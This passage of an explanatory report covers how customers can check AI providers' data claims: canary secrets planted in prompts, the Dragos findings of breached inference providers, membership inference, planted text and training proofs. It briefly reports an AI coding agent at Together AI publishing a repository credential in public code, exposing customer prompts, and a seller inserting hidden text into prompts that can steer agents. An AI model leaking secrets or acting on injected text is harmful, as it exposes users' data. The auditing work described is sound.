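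These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force on 27 July postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as many medical devices.

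An agent that only moves appointments is probably not high-risk under the EU AI Act, so its developer could keep the logs for a week or not at all. A hospital whose agent decides which emergency patients to treat first would have to keep them for at least six months. Article 12 requires the logs to help with tasks such as identifying risks and monitoring the system in use, but it sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, which includes some kinds of face recognition. The hospital could therefore keep each decision, the software version and the name of the responsible staff member on record for six months, and erase the text of the patient's messages sooner if it no longer needed them to explain the decision.

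## Planting secrets to find out whether prompts are kept and read

A log contains only what its operator recorded, so it rarely reveals copies that the operator hid or didn't know about. Customers can look for such copies by planting canary tokens, which are unique fake secrets or links that alert their owner when anyone uses them. If a developer puts one in a prompt to an inference provider and someone later uses it, the prompt has reached someone who used it for something besides answering it.

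The test doesn't need the provider's cooperation or anyone's real data. The developer of the patient's agent could set up a test mailbox with an email from an invented clinic to an invented patient, and end the email with a password for a portal nobody uses. The agent would fetch this email and send it to the provider like any other.

### One secret, one request, one route

The tester generates a random secret and records which request will carry it, along with the time, the provider, the model and the privacy settings. The tester then puts the secret in that request only, sends the request by one route and watches for anyone using the secret.

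The secret has to be impossible to guess. A link with 128 random bits is one of 2¹²⁸ possibilities, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Even if two million such links exist, the chance that a random guess matches one of them is about 6 × 10⁻³³. Anyone who opens the link must therefore have got it from a copy, and the tester can look up which request it came from. If the tester had sent the same link to two providers, either could have leaked it.

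When several companies handle a request, the tester can narrow down the source of a leak by sending different secrets over overlapping routes. If someone uses the secrets that went through a router but never those that went straight to the provider, the leak is probably at the router or somewhere it forwards requests. Testers also need to rule out a leak on their own side, which they can do by generating some secrets that they never send.

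Agents make it harder to tell who read a planted secret, because they resend a fetched email at every step and a router could choose a different provider each time. The tester therefore has to set a single provider beforehand. The patient could plant a fake password in her own mailbox, but her mail provider, the agent's developer and the inference provider would all have copies. If someone used the password, she would know that somebody had read the email but not who.

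The strength of the evidence also depends on the type of bait. A planted link shows when it was opened and from which internet address, but programs open links for many ordinary reasons. For example, a model with web search may open one just to answer the prompt. An attempt to use a fake key to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account is stronger evidence, because no provider needs to log in with a customer's key to answer a question about it.

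### What two million prompts caught

HD Moore, who created the security-testing tool Metasploit, is chief research officer at the industrial security company Dragos. From July to November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services, each prompt containing its own links and credentials. Moore (2026) published the results on 19 November in *Three breaches, endless leaks*. Constantin (2026) explains in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* that the AWS keys among these credentials worked but led to empty accounts.

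The team found that attackers had broken into at least three inference providers, the earliest in mid-July. None of the three knew until Dragos told them. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) describes the largest breach in the most detail. In a few short periods in late October, the team sent one provider about two hundred AWS keys, each in a single request. The attacker stole every request sent in those periods, tested some of the keys within hours, searched the accounts for more credentials and tried to add new users. Tens of thousands of calls to AWS used the stolen keys.

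Some of those keys came from requests the provider had rejected before any model ran. The attacker was therefore copying traffic where it entered the provider's systems. The team also saw secrets from two providers in use on one rented server, which suggests the same attacker had broken into both.

In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a zero data retention (ZDR) flag. The providers may still have kept their promise not to store those requests, because an attacker can copy requests as they arrive. "A privacy flag doesn't help when the attacker is already inside," Moore wrote. Encrypting each request so that only an attested program could read it, as an iPhone does for Apple's servers, would have left an attacker who copied requests on arrival with only scrambled text.

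Dragos thinks the attackers almost certainly also copied real customers' prompts, which travelled alongside the planted ones. An agent's request about a medical appointment contains no login credentials, but it would have been copied with the rest.

Other leaks happened without a break-in, on a marketplace for AI inference where the seller with the lowest price gets the request. Some sellers offered models cheaply, turned on request logging and collected whatever customers sent. They appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One, using a Mac in France, tried to log in to the researchers' servers by typing in passwords from two prompts by hand. The same machine then tested several planted AWS keys.

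The team had sent one of those keys through a different router, which was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The router's operator has since told Dragos that it stopped. The unique key revealed this extra step, which no policy or contract available to the customer would have disclosed.

The team separately traced about 2,000 paths that requests could take and found several hundred systems it could not identify. One seller was adding about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. Hidden text in a prompt can change what an agent does, so the risk goes beyond privacy.

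Some AI companies themselves visited links planted in prompts. One large US provider was still visiting a secret link more than two months after the team had sent it in a single request to the provider's search service. The systems of a Chinese AI lab fetched links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models between July and October. Among requests marked "no data collection" or ZDR, the share was about two-thirds. The flags therefore did not stop the lab's systems from opening the links, but the higher share doesn't necessarily mean that the flags attracted attention, since flagged and unflagged requests may have taken different routes.

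### MiniMax's explanation

Moore's report did not name the lab, but Reuters identified it as MiniMax on 26 November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données, Apple retire Talkie* (2026). MiniMax had published its own explanation two days earlier. The company said a security monitoring system had extracted links from some forwarded requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them, according to the anoni.net community's *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026). The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026) gives the stated aim as scanning for security threats.

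This may be true. Security software often opens links to check for malware, and the owner of a planted link sees the same kind of visit whether the visitor is a malware scanner, a program gathering training data or a thief. A hit shows that someone had access to the secret, but not why they used it.

The timing is only a weak clue. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that the test links were opened 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them. A scan that late could not have protected the customer who sent the link, but it might have helped MiniMax compile a list of dangerous sites.

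Even if the innocent explanation is right, MiniMax had stored links from ZDR requests. That refutes "not retained" and "not logged" for the links, though it doesn't show whether MiniMax trained on the prompts. MiniMax says it recorded only links and internet addresses, and found no sign in the requests it checked that anyone else had received the rest of a prompt or response. But a link alone can be revealing. If the clinic's email had included a link to the patient's booking, the link might have contained her reference number and the name of the department.

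Two other findings are harder to attribute to an automatic scan. In the first, someone posted a planted link in a chat on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, 24 days after the team sent it. Three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai opened it within two minutes. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so the person who posted it must have had a stored copy of the rest. The Hacker News concludes that this person was reading the full prompt, but a security log of links would have been enough. The six visitors may have been employees looking into the researchers' complaint, but even then the link had been kept for 24 days.

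Some of the prompts also mentioned private code repositories. After the link-opening stopped on 22 October, a program running on another company's cloud tried to download only the repositories mentioned in prompts to MiniMax's models. A scanner looking for malicious websites would have little reason to do this, but the planted addresses cannot show who was running the program. The News International reports that MiniMax did not comment on the download attempts or the Feishu chat.

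MiniMax has since turned off the monitoring system on the forwarding routes it has confirmed, and deleted the links from its security logs. The deletion protects customers whose real links were in those logs, but it also removes records that an outside investigator could have used to check how many links MiniMax kept, for how long, and who looked at them.

Some of these prompts reached MiniMax through other companies. Several US companies offer MiniMax's models, and the team found that prompts sent to such companies could trigger the same link-opening system. One provider, Novita, reported that a routing error had sent some customers' requests to MiniMax's own service, where third parties might have read or stored them. Novita did not say when this happened. Atlas Cloud, a US reseller of MiniMax's models, stopped sending traffic to MiniMax and told customers who had used three of those models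 to treat any secret they had sent as exposed.

### Stored samples and hacked servers

Together AI, another inference provider, had kept prompts itself. Its *Security event* (2026) disclosed a leak of some prompts that customers had submitted in June and July. The company had collected samples of prompts for software testing and stored them in a private online repository. *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one of the company's AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in public code. An intruder used the credential to download the samples, which included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted.

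Cornelißen (2026), in *Dragos*, reports that the intruder searched the samples for credentials. Together's case resembles that of Digi, the Hungarian provider that left customer records in a test database. In both cases, an outsider reached a copy made for testing. Together says it was authorised to collect the samples. It has since made zero data retention the default for new accounts and tightened its rules for coding agents.

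Phala's incident is more surprising because the company sells inference in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Cornelißen reports that an attacker took over a Phala server that was handling customers' requests without its full protections, and could read the requests as the server processed them. The incident affected requests sent through OpenRouter to one DeepSeek model between 21 October and 8 November.

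It is unclear from this account whether the server was running the model in a TEE. If it wasn't, a customer's device that required a valid attestation would have refused to send the prompt. But a developer who reaches a provider through a router may not check for one, and may know only that the provider advertises TEEs. If the server was using a TEE, the attacker must have either broken the hardware's protection or taken control of software inside it.

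Attackers can take control of such software without breaking the hardware. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes an intrusion at another confidential inference company. The attacker exploited a flaw in SGLang, the open-source program that ran the company's models, and could have observed requests on the affected server on 8 November, including those in confidential mode. As with the flaw in Apple's node software, attestation would not have revealed the intrusion to the customer.

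The NEAR AI attacker also reached 18 agents on an older system that did not use TEEs and retrieved their chat history, settings and logs. For an agent that handles email, the chat history could contain far more than a single intercepted request. Logs also exposed the access keys of two other customers.

### OpenRouter's response

OpenRouter lets customers restrict their requests to ZDR providers. It announced on 22 November, in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026), that it had removed three providers and withdrawn ZDR status from 125 endpoints. The researchers had flagged some of the providers involved, and OpenRouter removed other endpoints as a precaution. It also notified customers who might have been affected, and said the research had found no breach of OpenRouter itself.

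OpenRouter did not name the three providers. Cornelißen notes that neither company has said whether they are the same three that attackers broke into. To find out whether last month's prompts went to a hacked provider, a customer therefore has to rely on OpenRouter to notify them or on the provider to publish its own account. By 22 November, OpenRouter was linking to statements from Novita, Phala and Together, and acknowledged that some affected providers had not published one.

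OpenRouter is adapting the researchers' method so it can test providers continually, and is checking network paths for undisclosed forwarding. It will require "appropriate assurances and validation" before it restores ZDR status to an endpoint, but it hasn't said what validation would be enough.

A router is well placed to run such tests. It can send planted prompts over the same connection as its customers' prompts, so a provider can't identify them by their sender. But OpenRouter earns its money by connecting customers with providers, and its tests of providers would not show what OpenRouter itself does with prompts. A developer who wanted to check the router would have to plant its own secrets.

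### How little silence shows

Suppose OpenRouter retests an endpoint and nobody uses any of the planted secrets. How much this shows depends on two probabilities. Let p be the share of prompts that the provider keeps, and let q be the probability that someone uses a kept secret in a way the tester can see. Each planted secret then has a probability pq of producing a hit. If the trials are independent, the probability that n of them produce none is:

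(1 − pq)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest value of pq that the tester cannot rule out with 95% confidence:

pq = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 silent trials, pq is at most about 0.001, but the customer wants to know p, which requires dividing that bound by q.

| Probability that a kept secret is visibly used (q) | Share of prompts the provider could still be keeping after 3,000 silent trials | Silent trials needed to bring that share down to 1% |
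|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 300 |
| 0.1 | 1% | 3,000 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 30,000 |
| 0.001 | 100% | 300,000 |

A provider that passes 3,000 trials could still be keeping a tenth of all prompts if one kept secret in a hundred is ever used, or every prompt if one in a thousand is.

The tester can't infer q from silence, and q depends on who has the copy. It was close to 1 for the attacker who struck in late October, because every request the team sent in those periods led to a visible theft. It is close to zero for a provider that stores prompts on a disk and never looks at them. A silent test is therefore good evidence that nobody is stealing credentials from the prompts and trying them, but poor evidence that the prompts were not retained, which is what a ZDR customer was promised.

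The formula also assumes that each trial has the same chance of a hit, regardless of the others. Together's samples came mainly from four days between 24 June and 14 July. A tester who sent 3,000 prompts on one randomly chosen day in those three weeks would have had about an 81% chance of missing all four. A tester may learn little more from 3,000 prompts on one day than from a few dozen, so it is better to spread them over many days, accounts and models.

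The tester also has to keep watching for weeks. The visit to the Feishu link came after 24 days, and the US provider was still visiting its link after more than two months. A tester who stopped after a week would have missed the Feishu visit and might have recorded the trial as silent.

Now that Dragos has published its method, providers and thieves know what to look for. A provider might notice a new account that sends thousands of similar prompts, each containing a password, and delete those prompts while keeping everyone else's. The measured p would then apply only to the tests. Thieves can also avoid some bait, because an AWS key's identifier encodes its account number. A thief who knows which accounts Dragos uses can discard its keys without trying them.

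Testers can respond by imitating real traffic. An invented clinic email that an agent fetches during an ordinary scheduling task is harder to recognise than a prompt containing little besides an AWS key. It also helps to vary the accounts and wording and to use new kinds of secret. But realistic tests cost more, which makes it harder to run the tens of thousands that the table shows are needed.

A provider can defeat the test without recognising it or meaning to deceive anyone. Some companies remove passwords, keys and links from text before they store it, a sensible precaution that limits the damage if a thief gets in. The stored copies would then not contain the planted secrets, so nobody could find and use them. Training on the stored text would not set off an alert either. Detecting that requires planted text that can later show up in the model's behaviour. If the clinic's real email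 went through the same filter, the provider would still store the line about Ana's dialysis, because it is neither a password nor a link.

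## Testing and proving whether data was used for training

To check a claim that data was "not used for training", a verifier needs evidence from the finished model or from the training run that produced it. Several companies gave Ireland's Data Protection Commission commitments of this kind about private messages.

### Guessing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a given item was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) tried it on models built with Google's and Amazon's cloud services. One of the datasets contained hospital discharge records, so learning that a person's record was in it would reveal that they had stayed in hospital.

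Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, describe two possible worlds that turn the test into a game. Suppose an AI company has collected a training set that includes the clinic's email about the patient's appointment and her sister Ana's dialysis. The company flips a fair coin to decide whether to remove the email, then trains a model. The tester gets the email and access to the model, and has to guess whether the model trained on it. Two rates describe how well the tester does:

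- The true positive rate (TPR) is the probability of guessing "trained" when the company kept the email.
- The false positive rate (FPR) is the probability of guessing "trained" when the company removed it.

Researchers often summarise a test by its AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a random text from the training data than to a random text from outside it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. But a test used to support an accusation must have a low false positive rate, and a test with a decent AUC can still detect very few of the training texts when that rate is set at 1%.

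Training raises the probability that a model assigns to the texts it learns from. The simplest test therefore computes the model's loss on the email, which for a text x of n tokens is:

L(x) = −(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

A low loss means that the model gave the tokens high probabilities, based on the ones before them. But any language model gives high probabilities to the words in "please arrive ten minutes early", because thousands of clinics write it. Stronger tests compare the loss with that of a reference model, ideally one trained in the same way without the email. Both kinds of test need the probability the model gave each token. Anyone can compute this for a model with downloadable weights, but a provider can withhold it from customers.

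### Better experiments, modest results

Some early tests on large language models reported AUCs of about 0.8. Many of these results came from benchmarks that used older texts as training data and newer ones as unseen data. One benchmark used Wikipedia material from before 2017 and after 2023, so a program could separate the two groups by their dates and topics without querying the model. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) reports that the tests often barely beat random guessing in controlled comparisons, such as those in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024).

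Hayes and colleagues asked whether the tests had failed only because they lacked good reference models. They trained more than 4,000 reference models, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters, and used 128 for each main test. The AUC stayed below 0.7 for models trained only once on each text, with the total amount of data that a standard formula recommends for their size. One model trained on less than the recommended amount reached 0.753. Repeating the data also raised the AUC, from 0.573 after one pass to 0.797 after ten for a model with 140 million parameters.

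They also examined the 1,000 texts that the test most confidently identified as training data. The model had trained on 713 of these, but the researchers could not get it to reproduce any of those with meaningful probability. The easiest one to reproduce would have taken about 230,000 attempts. So if a chatbot reveals nothing when someone asks about Ana, that is weak evidence that its maker left the email out of the training data.

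*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 tests on texts matched for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. It used OLMo 2, a family of models whose training data is public. The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, compares the model's loss on a text with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink it. Another was a version of CAMIA that needed labelled examples of training data. Without those examples, CAMIA scored 0.65. Brave's *Membership Privacy Risks in LLMs* had presented CAMIA as nearly doubling the detection accuracy of earlier methods.

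The type of text mattered more than the stage of training. The more effective tests averaged 0.86 on specially written maths problems but 0.59 on everything else. They averaged 0.62 on WildChat, a collection of real people's conversations with chatbots that is probably the closest match to an agent's traces. Detection improved as the models grew from 1 billion to 13 billion parameters, then levelled off at 32 billion, so it is uncertain how the tests would perform on the largest commercial models.

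### One email or a whole mailbox

Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closest to playing the coin-flip game on a real model. The Allen Institute for AI has published the data for each training stage of its OLMo 2 models and the order in which it used that data. The researchers repeated one 50-billion-token stage of the smallest model's training. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and flipped a coin to choose which document of each pair to insert. For comparison, they used the institute's own model, which was trained on the same data without the inserted documents.

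Even with this ideal reference model, a single exposure was hard to detect. For documents that were new to the model before this training, the test reached an AUC of 0.767, but at an FPR of 1% it detected only 3.8% of those used in the training. If an auditor applied it to 10,000 emails, 100 of which had been in the training data, it would correctly flag about four and wrongly flag about 99. A refined score with a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31.4%, which would give about 31 correct flags but still about 99 wrong ones.

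Evidence accumulates quickly as more documents are tested. With 13 matched pairs, Banaei and colleagues had an 80% chance of detecting that a collection had been in the training data, at the usual 5% significance level. A hospital that suspects a company of training on thousands of its emails therefore has a much better chance of detecting it than Ana does with one. The hospital would still need similar emails that the company never had, and a good reference model. The researchers needed 14 pairs when their reference model was trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when they had only the published version from before the training stage. Outsiders usually have neither kind of reference model when they test a commercial model, and single-document tests without any reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

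Repetition again made a large difference, with the test catching most documents once the model had seen them between four and eight times. Because agents often resend an email at every step, a company that trained on raw traces without removing duplicates might expose its model to the clinic's email ten times. The model also partly forgot documents it saw early in the stage, which kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end.

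The experiment also showed how easily a tester could accuse the wrong company. Scientific papers that the researchers had never inserted also became more predictable to the model, because it had trained on related papers. This side effect was almost twice as large as the extra effect of inserting a paper. Rezaei and Liu (2022) had also found, in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, that tests often flag items that closely resemble one in the training data. The clinic probably sends every patient nearly the same email, so a positive result for Ana's sister might mean that the company trained on another patient's email.

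### Why a high score cannot prove training

Zhang and colleagues argue that these tests cannot prove that a commercial model trained on someone's data, however good the tests become. To make the accusation convincing, the tester has to show that the test rarely accuses an innocent company. If T(f, x) is the test's score for model f on text x, and S is the range of scores that leads to an accusation, the false positive rate is:

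FPR = Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S, for a model f trained without x]

The probability is defined over repeated training runs. To estimate it, the tester would have to train many models on the company's data without the email and count how many the test wrongly flags as trained on it. The tester doesn't know what else is in that data and couldn't afford the training anyway.

Researchers have tried substitutes for these missing models, but Zhang and colleagues object to each. Comparing the email with texts written after the company collected its data brings back the problem of dates. Comparing texts from just before and just after the cut-off is fairer, but it works only for that narrow period, and the company may have stopped collecting from that source long before the cut-off.

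A third option is to compare the probability a model assigns to a published text with the probability it assigns to unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which J. K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained without any of the books would still assign a much higher probability to "Harry Potter", because the name appears so often in reviews, fan sites and news articles. The test would then wrongly indicate that a company had trained on the books, even if it had removed them from its data.

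This last objection is weaker for a private email, which nobody reviews or quotes on the web. But the patient may have forwarded it or pasted part of it into a chat, and the other two objections still apply.

### Text planted at random

To remedy this, Zhang and colleagues propose that the tester create the alternatives beforehand and choose among them at random. Suppose the tester writes 100 versions of an invented clinic's email that differ only in the booking reference. The tester picks one at random, puts it in a test mailbox and keeps the other 99 secret. An agent fetches the email, and the agent's developer sends it to an inference provider. When the provider releases its next model, the tester computes the model's loss on all 100 versions.

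If the version from the mailbox has the lowest loss, the evidence that the model trained on it has p = 0.01. A model that never encountered the email may have odd preferences among the references, but it can rank only one of them first, and the chance that the tester drew that one is 1 in 100. In general, if X is the set of versions and the tester accuses the company whenever the planted version ranks among the top k, then:

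FPR ≤ k / |X|

This bound holds for any model and any training data, as long as the draw affected them only through the planted email, so the tester needs no reference model. The tester can give someone else a sealed record of the draw beforehand, so that the company can't claim the version was chosen after the results were seen.

The tester must also report every attempt. A tester who plants 100 such emails has about a 63% chance of seeing at least one rank first by luck. With only two emails, the chance that both rank first by luck is 1 in 10,000.

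A common measure of the result is exposure. If the planted version has rank r among the |X| possible ones, then:

exposure = log₂|X| − log₂ r

With 100 versions, the highest possible exposure is about 6.64. With 10,000, enough for every four-digit code, it is about 13.29. The probability of getting such a good rank by luck is 2 to the power of minus the exposure, so each extra unit halves it.

Like the other tests, this one needs token probabilities. If the provider returns only text, the tester can ask the model to complete the booking reference, but a model may rank the right reference first and still not produce it. Zhang and colleagues also accept a model's reproduction of a long, unusual passage from a short prompt as convincing evidence, because so many other continuations were possible.

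The writer can also watermark text by using a secret key to favour certain words, and a tester can later check whether the model favours them too. This can work when as little as 5% of the training text carries the watermark, but one customer's emails would be a tiny fraction of a large model's training data.

Planted text can prove that a model trained on a version of the email, but not who supplied it, so the tester has to send each version by a single route, as with planted credentials. Ana can't use the method because she controls neither the mailbox nor the clinic's wording. The method also tests only what happens to emails planted in advance.

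### Emails that become summaries or training tasks

Agents also create a difficulty that ordinary web text does not. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues, 2026), researchers at OpenAI trained models to rewrite rough emails as formal ones. Each planted email had a four-digit code that always appeared in the formal version the model learned to produce. In some experiments the rough version also included the code, and in others the researchers blacked it out.

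When the draft hid the code, the model had to memorise it to predict the answer, and a few repetitions could be enough. The model barely memorised the code when the draft showed it, even after extensive repetition, because it could copy the code from the draft.

An agent's trace usually resembles the second case. *Watermarking LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) explains that developers who train on traces normally exclude the results of tool calls from the loss, because the model did not write them. The model sees the clinic's email and learns which action to take next, but it isn't trained to predict the email's text. If the agent's reply repeats the booking reference, the model can copy it from the email. A company could therefore train on thousands of fetched emails, and a planted reference could still show almost no exposure.

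Measurements from one training run may not apply to another either. In one of Schwarzschild and colleagues' experiments, codes that appeared twice were clearly detectable when the data also included codes repeated up to 64 times. When every code appeared only twice, exposure fell to the level expected by chance.

Reinforcement learning leaves still less text to look for. In one common form, the model attempts a task many times, a program checks each attempt, and training makes the successful ones more likely. For example, a company might turn the clinic's email into the task "move this appointment" and reward the model when the booking changes. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* that this kind of training has no fixed answer whose probability a tester could measure. *From Representation to Readout* (2026)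 found that it left a far weaker signal of whether an example had been used than training on fixed answers did.

Liu and colleagues instead compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, measuring how much its success rate on a task had changed and how far its responses had shifted. The method's AUC was around 0.8 on maths problems and around 0.7 on tasks with tools. Their auditor had the weights of both versions, which an outsider testing a commercial service would not have. The method also worked poorly for tasks the model could already do, and moving an appointment may well be one of these.

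Companies can also generate new training data from users' records. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) describes AutoInteract, a system that needs only raw interaction logs with user IDs. It learns how each user behaves, then simulates that user working through new tasks with an agent. A model trained on the results might learn from the patient's habits even if the training data contained no sentence she wrote.

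Even plain rewriting weakens the tests. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, had language models paraphrase texts before another model trained on them. With a common training method that uses less computing power, the average AUC fell from about 0.68 to 0.58. It fell to about 0.53 when the rewriting also removed the documents' structure and details such as names and dates. Models trained on the paraphrases answered questions about the material at least as well as models trained on the originals. Paraphrasing doesn't remove every trace, since the tests kept an AUC of 0.7 to 0.8 under full training, which changes all of a model's weights.

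*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes planted text that can still be detected after rewriting. Some of it steers the model towards particular topics instead of relying on exact wording, and detection AUC stayed above 0.86 after full paraphrasing. A tester could plant an email about an unusual medical device. But if the company reduced the email to a booking task, the mention of the device might be lost along with the original wording.

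### Records that a verifier can replay

A company that left the emails out of training may want to prove it. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls any procedure for this a proof of training data. The company gives the verifier a training transcript, which records the data, the settings and the model's weights at intervals during training. If the transcript accounts for every change from the random starting weights to the finished model, and the clinic's email is not in the listed data, the email could not have influenced the model. Outside tests cannot show in this way that the email was left out.

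An earlier method, proof-of-learning, checks whether the recorded training steps are real. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust that would supply training data, explains that the company records the weights of each saved version of the model, the data used to reach them, and details such as the state of the training algorithm. The verifier repeats the training for some intervals of its choosing and rejects the proof if the resulting weights differ from the company's by more than a set tolerance.

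A dishonest company can try to pass this check with a false record that leads to the same final model. For instance, it could train on private emails first, then claim that the resulting weights were its random starting point. Among other defenses, Choi and colleagues propose making the company commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a computer generates the starting weights. The verifier can then regenerate the weights and check whether they match those in the company's record.

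Choi and colleagues also rely on models briefly overfitting to data they were just trained on. If the company claims to have used a document between two saved versions, the later version should predict it unusually well. A verifier could test for the same effect with the clinic's email, comparing each saved version with the one before it. This may reveal that the email was used in training even if the finished model shows little trace of it. In experiments, their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including all known attacks on proof-of-learning.

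The main difficulty is that replaying every step takes as much computation as training the model again, while replaying a sample can miss the step that matters. The stage of OLMo 2 that Banaei and colleagues repeated had 23,852 updates. If a company had slipped the clinic's email into one of them, a verifier who replayed 1% of the updates would have a 1% chance of replaying that one. Each update also covered about 2 million tokens, so one extra email might change the weights by less than the tolerance, which has to allow for small differences between computers.

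The verifier also needs access to the weights and the data. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* notes that commercial concerns may make companies hesitate to reveal them. Handing over the training data could also give other people's emails to another organisation.

### Cryptographic proofs and attested training runs

A zero-knowledge proof could avoid this disclosure, because it lets a verifier check that a computation produced a stated result without revealing the secret inputs. The company would publish cryptographic commitments to its dataset and model, then prove that running a particular training program on the dataset produced the model.

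This is currently practical only for small models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that one such system takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for VGG-11, an image-recognition network from 2014. At that speed, proving the 23,852 updates of the OLMo 2 stage would take about 248 days, and each update involves far more computation than a VGG-11 step.

Liang and colleagues make proofs for language models faster by leaving training out of the proof. The company commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some texts, and the company proves the model's score on them. For a model with 13 billion parameters, generating the proof took 131 seconds, counting only the main operations that Liang and colleagues had implemented. The proof does not directly show which data the company used.

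It could still make planted text more useful. The auditor can request the model's loss on a single text, so a company could prove the loss on each of the 100 versions of the invented email without revealing the weights. If each proof took 131 seconds, the whole test would take under four hours. The auditor would also have to confirm that the committed model is the one customers use, the kind of check IMMACULATE performs.

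Remote attestation can cover the training itself with less computation than a proof of every calculation, because the hardware only signs the result. A training program inside a trusted execution environment could hash each file it reads, train the model, and sign a statement that links the program, the dataset and the final weights. But a large training run uses thousands of processors, and the attestation would have to cover all of them and the connections between them. The company being checked would often own those machines too, so the physical attacks on memory are a serious concern.

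A list of file hashes is also easy to evade, since changing one space in the clinic's email would change its hash. Someone would have to search the text itself, perhaps with another attested program. That search would have the same difficulty detecting paraphrases as the monitors that check an agent's messages.

Even a perfect proof covers only the model it describes. The company could leave Ana's email out of the public model's training data but use it to train an internal model, or a small classifier that decides which users see which advertisements. It could also have the internal model write practice conversations and train the public model on those. The public model's dataset would then not contain the email, but the email would have influenced some of the data. To rule this out, the company would have to account for every computer that could have read the email.

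### A limit on what training can reveal

Differential privacy takes a different approach and limits how much any one record can affect the model. It requires that adding or removing the record barely changes the probability of any outcome of training. Two numbers define the limit, ε and δ, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. For every membership test, however clever, they imply:

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

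The table shows the highest possible true positive rate when the false positive rate is 1% and δ is close to zero.

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

With ε = 1, even a tester who knew everything else about the training data could detect at most 2.7% of the time that the clinic's email was used. With ε = 8, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%, which provides no guarantee because a detection rate can't exceed 100%. A company that advertises "differential privacy" without stating ε therefore tells its customers very little about how well their data is protected.

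The usual method limits how much each example can change the weights at each training step, then adds random noise. Ertan and colleagues note that this typically makes models less capable, needs careful tuning and is often hard to scale to large models.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one record. If ε = 1 protects a single copy of an email and the training data contains ten copies, the guarantee for all ten weakens to ε = 10. Ana may appear in her sister's mailbox, the agent's traces and several summaries. To protect her properly, the company would have to treat everything about her as one record, but it may not know which "Ana" each text refers to.

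Differential privacy does not support the claim "not used for training", because a company can train on the email and still satisfy the definition. A stronger guarantee also makes it harder for an outside tester to detect that the company trained on it. Ana might accept a model that reveals almost nothing about her, but the company promised not to train on the email.

Membership tests can check whether a company's ε is believable. Rearranging the inequality gives:

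ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an auditor plants records in a training run and detects 20% of them at a false positive rate of 1%, then, barring sampling error, ε must be at least about 3 and a claim of ε = 1 is false. A test that detects few records does not confirm the company's figure, since a better test might detect more. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends planting realistic records in the same run that produces the final model. Its experiments used a version of Google's Gemma 3 trained on emails from the former energy company Enron. Cryptographic certificates of private training also exist, but Liang and colleagues cite about 100 hours for one on CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny images.

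### Checking that a model has forgotten

If a company discovers that it trained on the clinic's email by mistake, it could delete the email and retrain the model from scratch. Machine unlearning is meant to avoid the expense of retraining by adjusting the existing model to remove the email's influence. Ideally, the adjusted model would be indistinguishable from one never trained on the email, much like the ideal world in Garg and colleagues' definition of deletion.

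*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, divides them into checks of a model's behaviour and checks of its parameters. A simple behavioural check is to run a membership test before and after unlearning. This can work for a text that appeared many times in the training data. If an email appeared only once, the test would probably have found nothing before unlearning, so finding nothing afterwards is no evidence that anything changed.

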